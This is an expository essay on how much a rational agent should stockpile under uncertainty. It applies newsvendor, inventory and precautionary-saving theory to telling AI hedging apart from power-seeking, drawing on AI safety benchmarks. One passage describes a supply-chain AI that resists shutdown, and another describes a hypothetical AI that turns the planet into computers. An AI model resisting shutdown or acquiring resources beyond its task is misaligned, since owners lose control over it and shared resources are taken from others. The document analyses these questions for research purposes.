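# How much a rational agent should stockpile when it does not know what its tasks will require

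## The question and the parts of the decision problem

Agents often have to gather resources before they know how much they will need. A hospital orders blood before it knows which patients will arrive, and a program may reserve computing time before it has read the job. How much to gather is an old question in economics and in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with stocks and schedules. Here, an agent's *need* is the quantity of a resource (money, computing credits, supplies, permissions) that its task turns out to require, and its *stock* is the quantity it holds before it knows its need.

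The question has recently come up for artificial agents too, because people who study AI safety worry about systems that acquire money, computing power or access that their tasks give them no reason to acquire. An agent that finishes a job with a lot left over may have sensibly hedged against a harder job, or it may gather whatever it can get regardless of the job, and an observer can't tell which from the leftovers alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI system that manages a supply chain, keeps backup suppliers in case of disruption and prefers to have its own computers because they let it respond faster. Neither habit requires a wish for power, since both are good ways to run a supply chain.

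To judge such a case, the observer needs to compare the agent's stock with the stock a *rational hedger* would have held in the same position. A rational hedger chooses its stock to maximize expected utility, given stated beliefs, costs and payoffs. The stock (or sometimes range of stocks) it would choose is the *baseline*.

### Why "more than was needed" is a poor yardstick

Researchers have mostly judged power-seeking in AI systems by a simpler standard, whether the agent took more than it needed. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town in which 25 residents, each run by a language model, work in three factories, exchange messages, give each other cash and sometimes rob each other. Every resident must spend about one unit of cash a day or die. A second language model reads the logs and counts several kinds of behaviour. Its instructions define power-seeking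 as action aimed mainly at control, influence or "surplus resources beyond what is required for short-term survival", and limit self-preservation to action against imminent harm such as starvation.

That leaves no category for a resident who saves in a good week for a bad month. The resident is in no immediate danger, and the definition counts its savings as surplus, so an annotator who follows the wording must either label the saving as power-seeking or leave it unlabeled.

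Yet the rules of this town give residents good reason to save. The designers start each one with 7 to 9 units, a "survival buffer" of about a week. The factories can produce at most 25 units a day, which is about what the initial 25 residents consume, and the production formula gives only about 17 if workers are spread evenly across the factories. Savings also protect against robbery. An attack succeeds with probability σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the attacker's cash, *b* is the target's, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). This probability is 50% when both have the same amount and about 12% when the target has two units more. A successful attack kills the target, so two days' worth of extra cash cuts the risk of death from a single attack by roughly three quarters.

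Zhang and colleagues, however, use the counts to compare towns whose residents they had steered toward different values, and they call the counts descriptive signals, not verdicts on intent. The examples in the instructions are also aggressive ones, such as attacks by residents who are already secure, so the annotator may well have ignored quiet saving. A coarse code can be good enough for comparing towns with the same rules, but it can't show whether a particular resident saved too much. A manual check of 30 annotated stretches of log found no labelling errors, which confirms only that the labels fit the definition.

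*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a benchmark that puts language models in charge of a Linux machine, applies a stricter version of the standard. It defines the "minimum necessary" resources and permissions for each task and measures how far the model exceeds them. This is reasonable for a single task known in full, but each run chains ten tasks on the same machine. The model can see the names of all ten from the start, but it receives the instructions one task at a time. A tool it keeps after the third task may be unnecessary for that task but useful for the seventh, and storing tools is one of the behaviors the benchmark is meant to catch. Azarm and colleagues concede that what a task requires can be as ambiguous to their AI judges as to the models. Human reviewers overruled the judge in 11 of the 51 cases it had flagged.

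Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) are more careful about this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of their 544 scenarios offers an agent three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and AI judges and human reviewers first confirmed that every tool could do the job. They grant that using a broad tool "may be rational" when the narrow ones can't do the job. But the agent still has to work out that the narrow tools suffice, which the designers already know. When the designers made narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors, the model GPT-5.2 turned to a broad tool at the outset in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that the failures make agents uncertain about what the narrow tools can do. A dropped connection is weak evidence that a tool is inadequate, so the switch may still have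 been excessive. Judging that requires assessing how strong the agent's evidence was, which the count of unnecessary permissions doesn't measure.

### A job of unknown size

A small example shows how badly hindsight can mislead. An agent must run a computing job that will take somewhere between 0 and 100 credits, with every amount equally likely. Credits cost 1 each before the job starts and 4 each once it is running. The agent has to finish the job, so it buys whatever is missing at the late price, and unused credits are worthless. If it buys *s* credits early and the job takes *D*, it pays

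cost = *s* + 4 × max(*D* − *s*, 0).

Suppose the agent buys 80 credits and the job takes 30. Fifty credits go to waste, so the agent has hoarded by the "more than was needed" standard. But an agent that buys *s* credits has an *s*-in-100 chance of leftovers whatever its motives, and it can be sure of having none only if it buys nothing early. That is expensive, because the average job takes 50 credits and the average bill at the late price is 200.

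An agent that buys 50 does much better. It has enough half the time and runs short by an average of 25 the other half, so it needs 12.5 late credits on average and its average bill is 50 + 4 × 12.5 = 100. An agent that buys 100 also pays 100, every time. It has a surplus after almost every job, but on average it pays half as much as the agent that never has a surplus. The cheapest stock is between 50 and 100.

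### What a baseline requires

The example is simple because it specifies several things that real situations leave open. Anyone who wants a baseline has to specify all of them.

| Input | Its value in the credit example |
|---|---|
| Distribution of need | Anything from 0 to 100, equally likely |
| Cost of acquiring and holding | 1 per credit bought early; storage is free |
| Cost of falling short | 4 per missing credit |
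| Shape of the payoff | Each unit of money matters as much as the last |
| Horizon and discount rate | One job, with no delay that matters |
| What the agent can learn, and when | Nothing before it buys; the exact need afterwards |
| What the agent can undo | No refunds, though it can still buy late |

The cost of acquiring is easy to leave out, especially in arguments about very capable machines. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, imagines a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the whole planet into computers, because each further increment of resources adds a little to its chance of settling the theorem. If resources are free, nothing in that reasoning tells the prover to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) pins down the condition. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be two sets of policies (rules for acting) open to an agent,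 with everything in Π₁ also in Π₂, and let *V*(π) be the expected value of a policy π. If the old options keep their values and cost nothing extra, then

sup *V*(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup *V*(π) over Π₁,

where "sup" is the best value attainable, or the limit that the policies can approach. More options cannot hurt, in other words, as long as they are free. They need not help either: a free 101st credit would do nothing for the job. And once credits cost 1 each the guarantee is gone, since an agent can then spend more on options than they are worth.

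Running short can have quite different consequences. A shortage of credits only means a higher bill, but in the simulated town a shortage kills the resident, who loses every later day along with the present one. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats running out as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. In such cases the loss from a shortage depends on the horizon, because an agent with a long future has more to lose.

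An agent's baseline can shrink or grow if it can learn what the job requires before buying or undo a purchase afterward. If the agent could read the job before buying, it would buy exactly what the job takes and pay 50 on average. If it could instead return unused credits at full price, it could buy 100, return whatever it didn't use, and still pay 50 on average. In the second case it would hold the maximum for a while, so an observer who did not know about the refund could easily mistake it for a hoarder.

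### Not knowing how much, which task or which goal

*Task uncertainty* covers several sorts of ignorance. In the credit example the agent knows what it has to do and only lacks a number.

An agent may also not know which task will come. The ten named tasks in the Linux benchmark are a mild case, since the model has their titles but not the details. Different tasks can require different resources, and even when they use the same one, the average need is a poor guide to how much to buy. If the agent is equally likely to get a heavy job that takes 100 credits or a clerical one that takes none, the average need is 50, the same as when needs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buying 50 now leaves the agent short by 50 half the time, for an average total cost of 150, while buying 100 costs 100. With evenly spread needs, both purchases cost 100 on average.

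The deepest kind of ignorance is not knowing the goal. An agent may have to prepare before anyone has told it what to aim for, or while its aim may still change. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, information, cognitive self-enhancement and open options among the things that writers on AI have proposed as convergent instrumental goals, which are means that serve a great many ends. That gives an agent some reason to stock up on general-purpose means, but it is hard to say how strong the reason is. Credits can be added up across tasks, but utilities under different goals have no common unit. Multiplying all the utilities under one goal by ten changes none of the choices that an agent with that goal would make, yet it gives the goal ten times the weight in any average over goals, so someone has to fix the scales before there is a baseline.

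### Expected utility, risk and time

The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximize expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the theory into a utility function *u* that gives each consequence a number, a probability for each event, and a norm that ranks acts by their probability-weighted average utility, EU = Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ). If utility is money saved, the norm ranks the agent's options from lowest to highest average bill. Buying nothing ranks last because its average bill is the highest, at 200, and buying 50 ties with buying 100.

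*Risk aversion* breaks that tie. A risk-averse agent prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Within expected utility theory, this happens when each further unit of money lost reduces utility more than the one before. Buying 100 costs 100 for certain, whereas buying 50 can end up costing anywhere from 50 to 250, so the risk-averse agent buys 100. The encyclopedia entry also lists risk aversion among four challenges to the theory, since some seemingly reasonable attitudes to risk fit no utility function. Imprecise probabilities are another of the four, and they matter here because the baseline should be a range when the evidence supports several distributions of need.

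*Discounting* gives later payoffs less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a late credit that costs 4 a year from now counts as 3.6 today, which makes buying early slightly less attractive. With a factor of 0.25, it counts as 1, and even an agent certain to need the credit would gain nothing by buying early.

The usual model for a sequence of decisions is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and action. If jobs keep arriving and leftover credits keep their value, the state is the number of credits in hand, the action is the number to buy, and the reward is minus the money spent. The agent needs a policy, which specifies how many credits to buy in each possible state.

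In a *partially observed* Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the whole state. It receives signals and acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Suppose half of all jobs are small (0 to 50 credits) and half are large (50 to 100), with every amount within each range equally likely. An agent that cannot tell which kind it has starts with the same belief as in the credit example. A job title such as "full backup" should lead it to expect a larger job and buy more credits. The residents of the simulated town are in a similar position because they see only part of the town, remember only three days, and cannot know who is planning to rob them.

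### Rational relative to what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls decision theory a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. An agent convinced that every job takes 100 credits is rational to buy 100, even if the conviction is foolish. A baseline therefore always depends on the beliefs and payoffs used to calculate it, and an observer who reports one has to state whose they are.

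The choice of payoffs matters most when the agent's interests differ from its owner's. The supply-chain system in *The AI Risk Spectrum* also resists shutdown during critical periods, because downtime interferes with its objective. Under a baseline that counts only deliveries, resisting would be the right choice. If the owner considers losing control of the system a harm, the payoffs should include that harm, and resisting may well become the wrong choice.

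An observer usually cannot infer the inputs to an agent's decision from a single purchase. A stock of 100 credits could belong to an agent that dislikes risk, one that expects either a heavy job or a clerical one, or one that always takes everything on offer. To tell these apart, the observer has to change the prices or the needs and see whether the stock changes.

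## How much to buy before a task of unknown size

The cheapest stock in the credit example is between 50 and 100 credits. An agent can find it by considering one credit at a time, without trying every number in the range.

Economists call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a street seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. According to Porteus (2008), in *The Newsvendor Problem*, it arises whenever the amount of a resource needed is random, someone must decide beforehand how much to have, and the costs of having too much or too little are known.

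### One more credit

Suppose the agent plans to buy *s* credits and is considering one more. If the job takes *s* credits or fewer, the agent wastes the money it spent on the extra credit. If the job takes more, the extra credit replaces one that the agent would have bought late.

The leftover cost, *c*ₒ, is the loss on a unit that turns out to be unnecessary, and the shortage cost, *c*ᵤ, is the loss from lacking a unit that turns out to be necessary. For the credits, *c*ₒ is 1, and *c*ᵤ is 3 rather than 4 because an agent that runs short has kept the 1 it didn't spend early.

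Let *F*(*s*) be the probability that the job takes no more than *s* credits. The extra credit then brings an expected loss of *F*(*s*) × *c*ₒ and an expected gain of (1 − *F*(*s*)) × *c*ᵤ. At a small stock the gain is larger, because the job will probably need the credit. As the stock grows the gain shrinks and the loss grows, so the agent should keep buying until the two are equal:

*F*(*s*\*) = *c*ᵤ / (*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ).

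The right-hand side is the *critical fractile*, the probability of having enough at which buying one more unit breaks even on average. *Notes 3 Random variables*, a handout from Northwestern University's business school, derives it this way for a shop that sells perishable goods. The shop's shortage cost is the profit on a missed sale, and its leftover cost is the purchase price minus what it can recover on an unsold item. Lecture notes also titled *The newsvendor problem* write the fractile as 1 − *p*/*q*. For the credits, *p* is the early price and *q* is the late price, which gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

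Every need from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the agent should stock 75 credits to have a 75% chance of having enough. It runs short on one job in four. When it does, it needs 12.5 more credits on average, so it buys an average of 3.125 late credits per job. Its average bill is 75 + 4 × 3.125 = 87.5, compared with 100 if it stocks either 50 or 100.

This agent finishes three out of four jobs with credits left over. When need has a continuous distribution, the best stock leaves a surplus with probability equal to the critical fractile, so a rational agent will have leftovers more often when shortages cost more.

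Buying slightly more or less than 75 adds little to the average bill, which is 87.5 + (*s* − 75)²/50 for a stock of *s*. An agent that buys 65 or 85 pays, on average, only 2 more than the minimum.

### The shape of the need, and the agent's taste for risk

The fractile is a probability, so converting it to a quantity requires a distribution of need. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* gives an example with a leftover cost of 2 and a shortage cost of 6, which again makes the fractile 0.75. Need in the example follows an exponential distribution, in which small needs are common and very large ones are rare. The best stock is 1.39 times the average need, or about 69 credits for a job that averages 50. With the same costs and average need, the best stock is 63.5 credits if need follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 20, and 100 credits if the job is equally likely to take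 100 credits or none.

Often the amount a task needs varies in steps, and no stock's probability of being enough exactly equals the fractile. Say the job takes 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 credits, each with probability one fifth. A stock of 50 is enough 60% of the time and a stock of 75 is enough 80% of the time. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* gives the right rule, which is to buy the smallest stock whose probability of being enough is at least the fractile. Here that stock is 75. The lecture notes on *The newsvendor problem* instead end with the largest stock whose probability of being enough does not exceed the fractile, which would be 50. That looks like a slip, since the inequality just above it implies that the next step up is still worth buying. The average bill is also lower with a stock of 75, at 95, than with a stock of 50, at 110.

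All these figures minimize the average bill. A risk-averse agent should buy more than 75 credits, because a late purchase always adds to a bill that is already high. A risk-averse newsvendor should instead order fewer papers, because the safe choice there is to order none, which can't lose money.

### From bank reserves to naval stores

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth studied this problem before it was named. In *The mathematical theory of banking*, which he read in 1886 and published in 1888, he asked how a bank should prepare for withdrawals it cannot predict. Cash in the vault earns little, but a bank without enough of it has to raise money in a hurry. In the terms used here, cash is the stock and withdrawals are the need.

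The modern theory came out of military planning. Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, describes how the US Office of Naval Research brought the economists Kenneth Arrow and Jacob Marschak to RAND, the US Air Force's think tank, in the summer of 1950 to work on logistics. They and the mathematician Theodore Harris wrote the paper that started more than a decade of military-funded research on inventories. They meant the paper, *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951), to cover much more than stored goods, and they mention hospitals, reserves of manpower and stand-by devices.

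Their one-period model allows for more kinds of cost than the credit example. Leaving out discounts for large orders, the best stock *s* satisfies

*c* + *b* = *A* *f*(*s*) + (*B* + *a*)(1 − *F*(*s*)).

The left side is the cost of one more unit, which is its price *b* plus its storage cost *c*. The right side is the unit's expected saving. *A* is a fixed penalty for running out at all, *B* is a penalty for each missing unit, *a* is the value of each unit delivered, and *f*(*s*) is the probability density of need at *s*, roughly the chance that the need is exactly *s*. With no fixed penalty, the chance of running short should equal (*c* + *b*)/(*B* + *a*). For the credits, storage is free, a credit costs 1 and a missing one costs 4, so the chance is one in four, as before.

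Earlier writers had picked an acceptable probability of running out. Arrow and colleagues objected that any such choice contains a hidden judgment of how bad a shortage is, and that this judgment should be stated openly. They also thought the probability was useful as a check, because penalties are hard to estimate outside business. If need is normally distributed, someone who stocks two standard deviations more than the average need is acting as if the penalty for each missing unit were 44 times the cost of stocking one. At three standard deviations the ratio is 740.

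An observer can apply the same method to an agent. In the running example, an agent that always buys 95 credits acts as if late credits cost 20 each, because 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If late credits actually cost 4, the gap between 4 and 20 measures how much of the agent's buying remains to be explained, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

### When the best stock is below the average need

An agent that doesn't know how much a task will require should stock more than it expects to need only if running short would be worse than having leftovers.

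If the late price drops from 4 to 1.25, a credit bought early saves only 0.25 when the job needs it and still wastes 1 when it doesn't. The fractile falls to 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2, so the best stock is 20 credits, well below the average need of 50.

| Credits bought early | Chance of having enough | Average bill, late price 4 | Average bill, late price 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 148 | 60 |
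| 50 | 50% | 100 | 65.6 |
| 75 | 75% | 87.5 | 78.9 |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

At the lower late price, an agent that stocks up for the average task does worse than one that buys nothing in advance. The break-even late price is 2, where the fractile is one half and the agent should stock the median need.

The fractile also determines whether more uncertainty should raise or lower the best stock. Suppose the agent learns that the job will take between 40 and 60 credits. The average is still 50, but the best stock is now 55 at the high late price and 44 at the low one, instead of 75 and 20. Returning to the wider range would raise the best stock by 20 credits at the high price and lower it by 24 at the low one. So an agent that buys more when it is less certain is not necessarily hedging sensibly, because it should buy less if late credits are priced at 1.25.

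### When credits are free

Now suppose early credits cost nothing. The leftover cost is then zero, so the fractile is 4/(4 + 0) = 1, and the agent should make sure it has enough. A hundred credits would do, but so would 101 or a million, and the total cost is zero in each case.

The baseline is then the whole set of stocks from 100 upward. By this standard, an agent with 60 credits has too few, but no agent can have too many. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* avoids the case by assuming that both costs are positive. The case is harder to set aside when studying acquisitive behavior, because the designer of a simulated environment can easily make resources available and forget to charge for them. An agent that takes everything in such an environment may be greedy, but a rational hedger could do the same.

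Even a tiny price for early credits means there is a single best stock again. At 0.01 per early credit, the fractile is 0.9975 and the agent should buy 99.75 credits. But this price barely discourages overbuying, since an agent that buys 1,000 credits pays only about 9 more, slightly over the price of two late credits. A designer who wants excess to be visible should set the price high enough that the excess costs a noticeable amount.

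If need has no upper limit and credits are free, the agent has no best stock, because each further credit slightly reduces the chance of falling short. Turner's theorem prover, which turned the planet into computers, is in this position. Here too, even a small price makes the best stock finite. With a normally distributed need (mean 50, standard deviation 20) and a late price of 4, the best stock is 63.5 at an early price of 1, 106 at a price of 0.01, and 131 at a price of 0.0001. Cutting the early price ten-thousandfold therefore only roughly doubles the stock. The stock grows this slowly because very large needs are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A distribution with more weight on huge jobs would justify a much larger stock.

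Resources that are free to the agent may still cost someone else something. Arrow and colleagues address this in a footnote about departments within a larger organization. A department head can't work out how the department's purchases affect the whole organization, because that depends on what the other departments are doing. The organization can solve this by giving every department a list of "intrinsic prices", chosen so that a department that does best for itself at those prices also does best for the whole. If an agent's credits come from a pool that other users share, the owner can likewise put a price on them even though the agent pays nothing. The baseline at that price is again a single number. It is the right standard for judging whether the stock served the owner, but it would be unfair to call the agent irrational for missing it if nobody had told the agent the price.

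### When almost enough is worth nothing

An agent that runs short during a task can't always buy more. Arrow and colleagues quote Richard III, who had lost his horse and offered his kingdom for another.

Suppose the job pays *V* if the agent's stock covers it and nothing otherwise, with no chance to buy more. Credits still cost 1, and need is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Up to a stock of 100, the expected payoff is

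*V* × *s*/100 − *s* = *s* × (*V*/100 − 1).

Each credit, from the first to the last, raises the chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth *V*/100. If *V* is below 100, this is less than the credit's price, so the agent should buy none. If *V* is above 100, it is more than the price, so the agent should buy all 100. At exactly 100, it makes no difference how many the agent buys. The baseline therefore jumps from 0 to 100 as *V* goes from 99 to 101, and an observer who misjudges the value of the task by 2% can mistake an agent that is hedging perfectly for one that hoards compulsively.

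The reason is the term *A* *f*(*s*) in the equation above. When only complete success counts, an extra credit helps only if it is the last one missing. If all needs are equally likely, the chance of that is the same at every stock level. If the distribution of needs is bell-shaped, the chance rises toward the middle of the range and then falls. Arrow and colleagues show that two stock levels can then satisfy the equation. The agent should not stop at the lower one, because the credits just beyond it are worth more than the ones just before it. It should either continue to the higher one or buy nothing.

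If need follows the normal distribution used above, the agent should buy nothing until *V* reaches about 84, at which point it should buy 70 credits at once. The stock then grows gradually, to 83 when *V* is 200 and to 104 when *V* is 2,000. The agent still accepts about a 5% chance of failure at *V* = 200 and about 0.3% at *V* = 2,000. Higher stakes justify a larger reserve, but this tenfold increase adds only 21 credits. The importance of a task therefore does little to justify holding 500 credits, unless the agent had reason to expect tasks far larger than this distribution makes likely.

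### When jobs keep coming

Many resources can be kept for later, so a leftover is worth whatever it will save in future. During the Second World War, the French engineer Pierre Massé had to decide how much water to release each month from hydroelectric reservoirs in the Pyrenees. Water he used at once saved scarce coal, and water he kept back would save coal later. According to Klein, his rule was to keep releasing water as long as its value in the turbines now exceeded its expected value in the reservoir.

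Suppose jobs arrive one after another and unused credits carry over at a storage cost of 0.1 each per job. A leftover credit saves the agent from buying one before the next job, so the agent loses only 0.1 on it instead of the full price of 1. The shortage cost is still 3, so the fractile rises to 3/3.1, or about 0.97, and the agent should start each job with 97 credits instead of the 75 it would buy for a single job.

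The agent can do this by topping its stock up to 97 before each job, which means buying as many credits as the last job used. This is a *base-stock rule*, in which the agent buys enough each time to return to a fixed target. *Stochastic Inventory Control*, a university course chapter, proves such rules optimal by *dynamic programming*, which solves the last period first and works backward, using the value of leftovers in each period to solve the one before. The target can change as the end approaches. Before the last job, the agent should aim for 75 because leftovers are worthless again.

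A fixed cost for each order changes the pattern. An agent may have to interrupt a human to approve every purchase, for instance, however small it is. Topping up after each job would then be wasteful, and the agent does better to let its stock run down and then buy a lot. Businesses had long done this with two bins, reordering when the first was empty and living off the second until the delivery came. Arrow and colleagues turned the practice into the (*s*, *S*) *rule*: do nothing while the stock is above *s*, and when it falls to *s* or lower, order enough to bring it up to *S*. (In this rule *s* is the reorder point, no longer the amount bought before a single job.)

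They work out the long-run average cost for needs that follow an exponential distribution, with a fixed penalty *A* for running out, a storage cost *c* per unit per period and a fixed cost *K* per order. Measuring the stock in average jobs and minimizing that cost over both numbers gives

*S* − *s* = √(2*K*/*c*) and *s* = ln(*A*/*c*) − ln(1 + √(2*K*/*c*)).

Suppose an average job takes 50 credits, storing 50 credits for one period costs 1, running out costs 100, and placing an order costs 2. The agent should order only when it has 175 credits or fewer, and then buy enough to reach 275. Each order is therefore at least 100 credits, twice what an average job takes. If orders had no fixed cost, the agent would top up to 230 every period. An observer who didn't know about the ordering cost could easily misread one of the large orders.

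A fixed cost per order justifies holding a stock even when nothing is uncertain. In the simplest model of Arrow and colleagues, demand is constant and known. An agent that uses exactly 50 credits a day, pays 4 for each order and pays 0.04 a day to store each credit should buy 100 credits every second day. Half the time it holds more than a day's supply, only to save on order fees and not as a hedge.

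Arrow and colleagues looked for the best (*s*, *S*) rule and did not ask whether another kind of rule might beat it. Later proofs showed that, under suitable conditions, none can. *The Genesis of "Optimal Inventory Policy"* cites a 1953 paper by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz and Herbert Scarf's proof, published in 1960. According to *A Note on the Optimality of (S, s) Policies in Inventory Theory*, Scarf's proof requires an ordering cost that is a fixed charge plus a price per unit, and expected storage and shortage costs that are convex, meaning that they curve upward as the stock moves away from its best level. *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* extends the result to an endless series of jobs and to orders that take time to arrive.

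All-or-nothing tasks carry a fixed penalty for running out, which can violate the convexity condition. *The Optimality of (s, S) Policies for a Stochastic Inventory Problem* allows a lump-sum penalty as well as a penalty per missing unit, and shows that the (*s*, *S*) rule is still optimal if larger needs are never more likely than smaller ones. The even spread in the credit example and the exponential distribution both meet that condition. A bell-shaped distribution with its peak at 50 does not, so the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy for it has the (*s*, *S*) form.

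### Many jobs, one stock

An agent that runs several jobs at once needs a smaller reserve for each if it supplies them all from a single stock. Large needs in some jobs tend to be offset by small needs in others, so the total is easier to predict than the needs of each job.

In the earlier example of a normally distributed need with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and prices of 1 and 4, the best stock for a single job is 63.5 credits, a reserve of 13.5 above the mean. Sixteen separate agents with one job each would hold 216 credits in reserve, on top of the 800 that their jobs take on average. If one agent ran all sixteen jobs from a common stock and their needs were independent, the standard deviation of the total need would be only 20 × √16 = 80, because it grows with the square root of the number of jobs. The best reserve would then be 54 credits in total, or 3.4 per job.

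This idea also goes back to Edgeworth. Under plausible conditions, a bank's best reserve rises with the square root of its liabilities, so a bank with a hundred times the deposits needs only ten times the reserve. This gives large banks an advantage over small ones. It also means that anyone judging an agent's stock has reason to count its jobs first. An agent with sixteen jobs might hold exactly the right amount at 854 credits, yet look like a hoarder to an observer who knows of only one job. If the agent instead set aside a reserve of 13.5 credits for each of the sixteen jobs separately, its total reserve would be four times what it needs.

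Pooling helps this much only if the needs are independent and any credit can go to any job. Jobs that draw on the same data or fail for the same reason tend to be large together. A correlation of just 0.1 between each pair of jobs raises the best pooled reserve from 54 credits to 85, and if all sixteen needs were perfectly correlated, it would return to 216.

When late credits are cheap, pooling jobs increases the total stock. At a late price of 1.25, sixteen separate agents should each hold 33 credits, 17 below the average need, for a total of 531. One agent with all sixteen jobs should hold 733, because it can predict the total need well enough to buy most of it at the lower early price.

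## How large a reserve to carry when needs keep arriving

An agent that buys credits pays for its reserve with money, while an agent with a fixed supply must give up using some of its credits now. Households make the same tradeoff when they save, and economists call the part of their saving that is due to uncertainty *precautionary saving*. The theory shows how much uncertainty should add to a reserve and under what conditions the reserve should stop growing.

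### Why disliking risk is not enough

Suppose an agent has 250 credits to last it for two periods. In the first period it can put as many as it likes into useful work. In the second, an unavoidable need that averages 50 credits comes first, and whatever remains goes into the same kind of work. Let *c* be the number of credits the agent uses now, *s* = 250 − *c* the stock it carries over, and *D* the later need. The agent chooses *c* to maximize

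*u*(*c*) + E[*u*(*s* − *D*)],

where E stands for the average over possible needs. Moving one credit from the first period to the second costs the agent *u*′(*c*), the marginal utility of using it now. It gains *u*′(*s* − *D*), which depends on how large the need turns out to be. The stock is right when the two are equal on average:

*u*′(*c*) = E[*u*′(*s* − *D*)].

Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, derives this condition for a consumer whose future income is uncertain. The agent's problem is the same because an unexpected need leaves it as short as a payment that doesn't arrive.

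If the need is certain to be 50, the agent uses 100 credits now and carries 150, which leaves 100 for later work. If the need is instead 30 or 70 with equal probability, carrying 150 leaves either 120 or 80. The agent should carry more if this uncertainty raises the average marginal utility of a saved credit.

An agent with the quadratic utility function *u*(*x*) = 200*x* − *x*²/2 has marginal utility 200 − *x*. One more credit is worth 80 to the agent if it has 120 left and 120 if it has 80 left. The average is 100, the same as without the uncertainty. The agent is risk averse and would give up about 2 credits to be rid of the uncertainty, but because the uncertainty doesn't make another saved credit more useful on average, it still carries 150.

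With *u*(*x*) = −10,000/*x*, however, the agent should carry about 153 credits instead of 150. Marginal utility is now 10,000/*x*², which is 1 when the agent has 100 credits left, 0.69 when it has 120 and 1.56 when it has 80. The average of the last two is 1.13, so the uncertainty makes a saved credit 13% more valuable.

Uncertainty leads to extra saving when marginal utility is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Kimball credits this general result to Leland (1968) and Sandmo (1970). Risk aversion only requires marginal utility to fall. Economists relied for years on quadratic utility, whose marginal utility falls in a straight line, because they could solve the models on paper. In *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, Carroll (2001) points out two oddities of quadratic utility: the consumer becomes more risk averse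 as it gets richer, and beyond a "bliss point" (200 credits in the example) more consumption makes it worse off.

### Measuring prudence

Kimball called the strength of this motive *prudence*. Risk aversion is a dislike of uncertainty, while prudence is how strongly an agent prepares for uncertainty it can't avoid. The usual measure of absolute risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′. Kimball's measure of *absolute prudence*, −*u*‴/*u*″, has the same form but uses derivatives one order higher. *Relative prudence* is absolute prudence multiplied by *x*, the amount the agent has to use.

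The measure gives a quantity as well as a ranking. Suppose an agent facing a small risk receives just enough extra wealth to make it use as much now as it would have without the risk. That extra wealth, the *precautionary premium*, is approximately

absolute prudence × variance / 2.

Kimball also shows that an agent with higher absolute prudence than another at every level of *x* needs a larger premium for every risk, however large.

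With exponential utility, *u*(*x*) = −e^(−*ax*), absolute prudence is simply the constant *a*. If the later need follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and there is neither interest nor impatience, the two-period condition becomes

e^(−*ac*) = e^(−*a*(*s* − *μ*) + *a*²*σ*²/2).

Taking logarithms and writing *W* for the whole supply, so that *c* = *W* − *s*, gives

*s* = (*W* + *μ*)/2 + *aσ*²/4.

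The first term is the stock the agent would carry if it knew the need, and the second is its precautionary saving. With 250 credits and a mean need of 50, the first term is 150, which leaves 100 credits to use now. With *a* = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 20, the second is 0.1 × 400/4 = 10, so the agent carries 160 credits and uses 90. The precautionary premium is 20 credits, because the agent would need 270 credits to use 100 now despite the uncertainty. If the standard deviation doubles to 40, precautionary saving rises to 40, and the agent with 250 credits uses only 60 now.

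When uncertainty doubles, a newsvendor's margin above the mean need only doubles, while precautionary saving quadruples because it grows in proportion to the variance. At prices of 1 and 4, the newsvendor's best reserve for a normally distributed need with a standard deviation of 20 was 13.5 credits above the mean, and doubling the standard deviation would raise that to 27. An agent that quadruples its reserve when uncertainty doubles may therefore be responding correctly if it faces a precautionary saving problem, but overreacting if it faces a newsvendor problem.

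An agent with *a* = 0.1 is very cautious and would pay 20 credits to escape a risk with a standard deviation of 20. At *a* = 0.01, the extra saving is only one credit.

Exponential utility also implies, strangely, that extra saving doesn't depend on how much the agent owns. The agent above would add 10 credits to its stock whether it started with 250 or 25,000. Carroll and Toche (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, call this a knife-edge case, unrepresentative of how uncertainty affects behavior. They also object that a consumer with exponential utility generally plans negative consumption in some circumstances.

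The more common assumption is *constant relative risk aversion*, *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*), where a higher *ρ* means more risk aversion. Relative prudence is then the constant *ρ* + 1, and absolute prudence is (*ρ* + 1)/*x*, which shrinks as the agent has more to use. The function −10,000/*x* is the case *ρ* = 2, apart from a scale factor that doesn't affect choices. With that function, the agent saved about 3 extra credits when it had roughly 100 to use per period. With 1,000 per period and the same risk, it would save only about 0.3 extra.

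### Where the reserve stops growing

This weakening of the motive matters most when needs and income keep arriving. Carroll's model household has an income that grows by 3% a year, fluctuates around that trend, and drops to almost nothing in one year out of 200. The household is also impatient, meaning it would spend more than its income if its future were certain.

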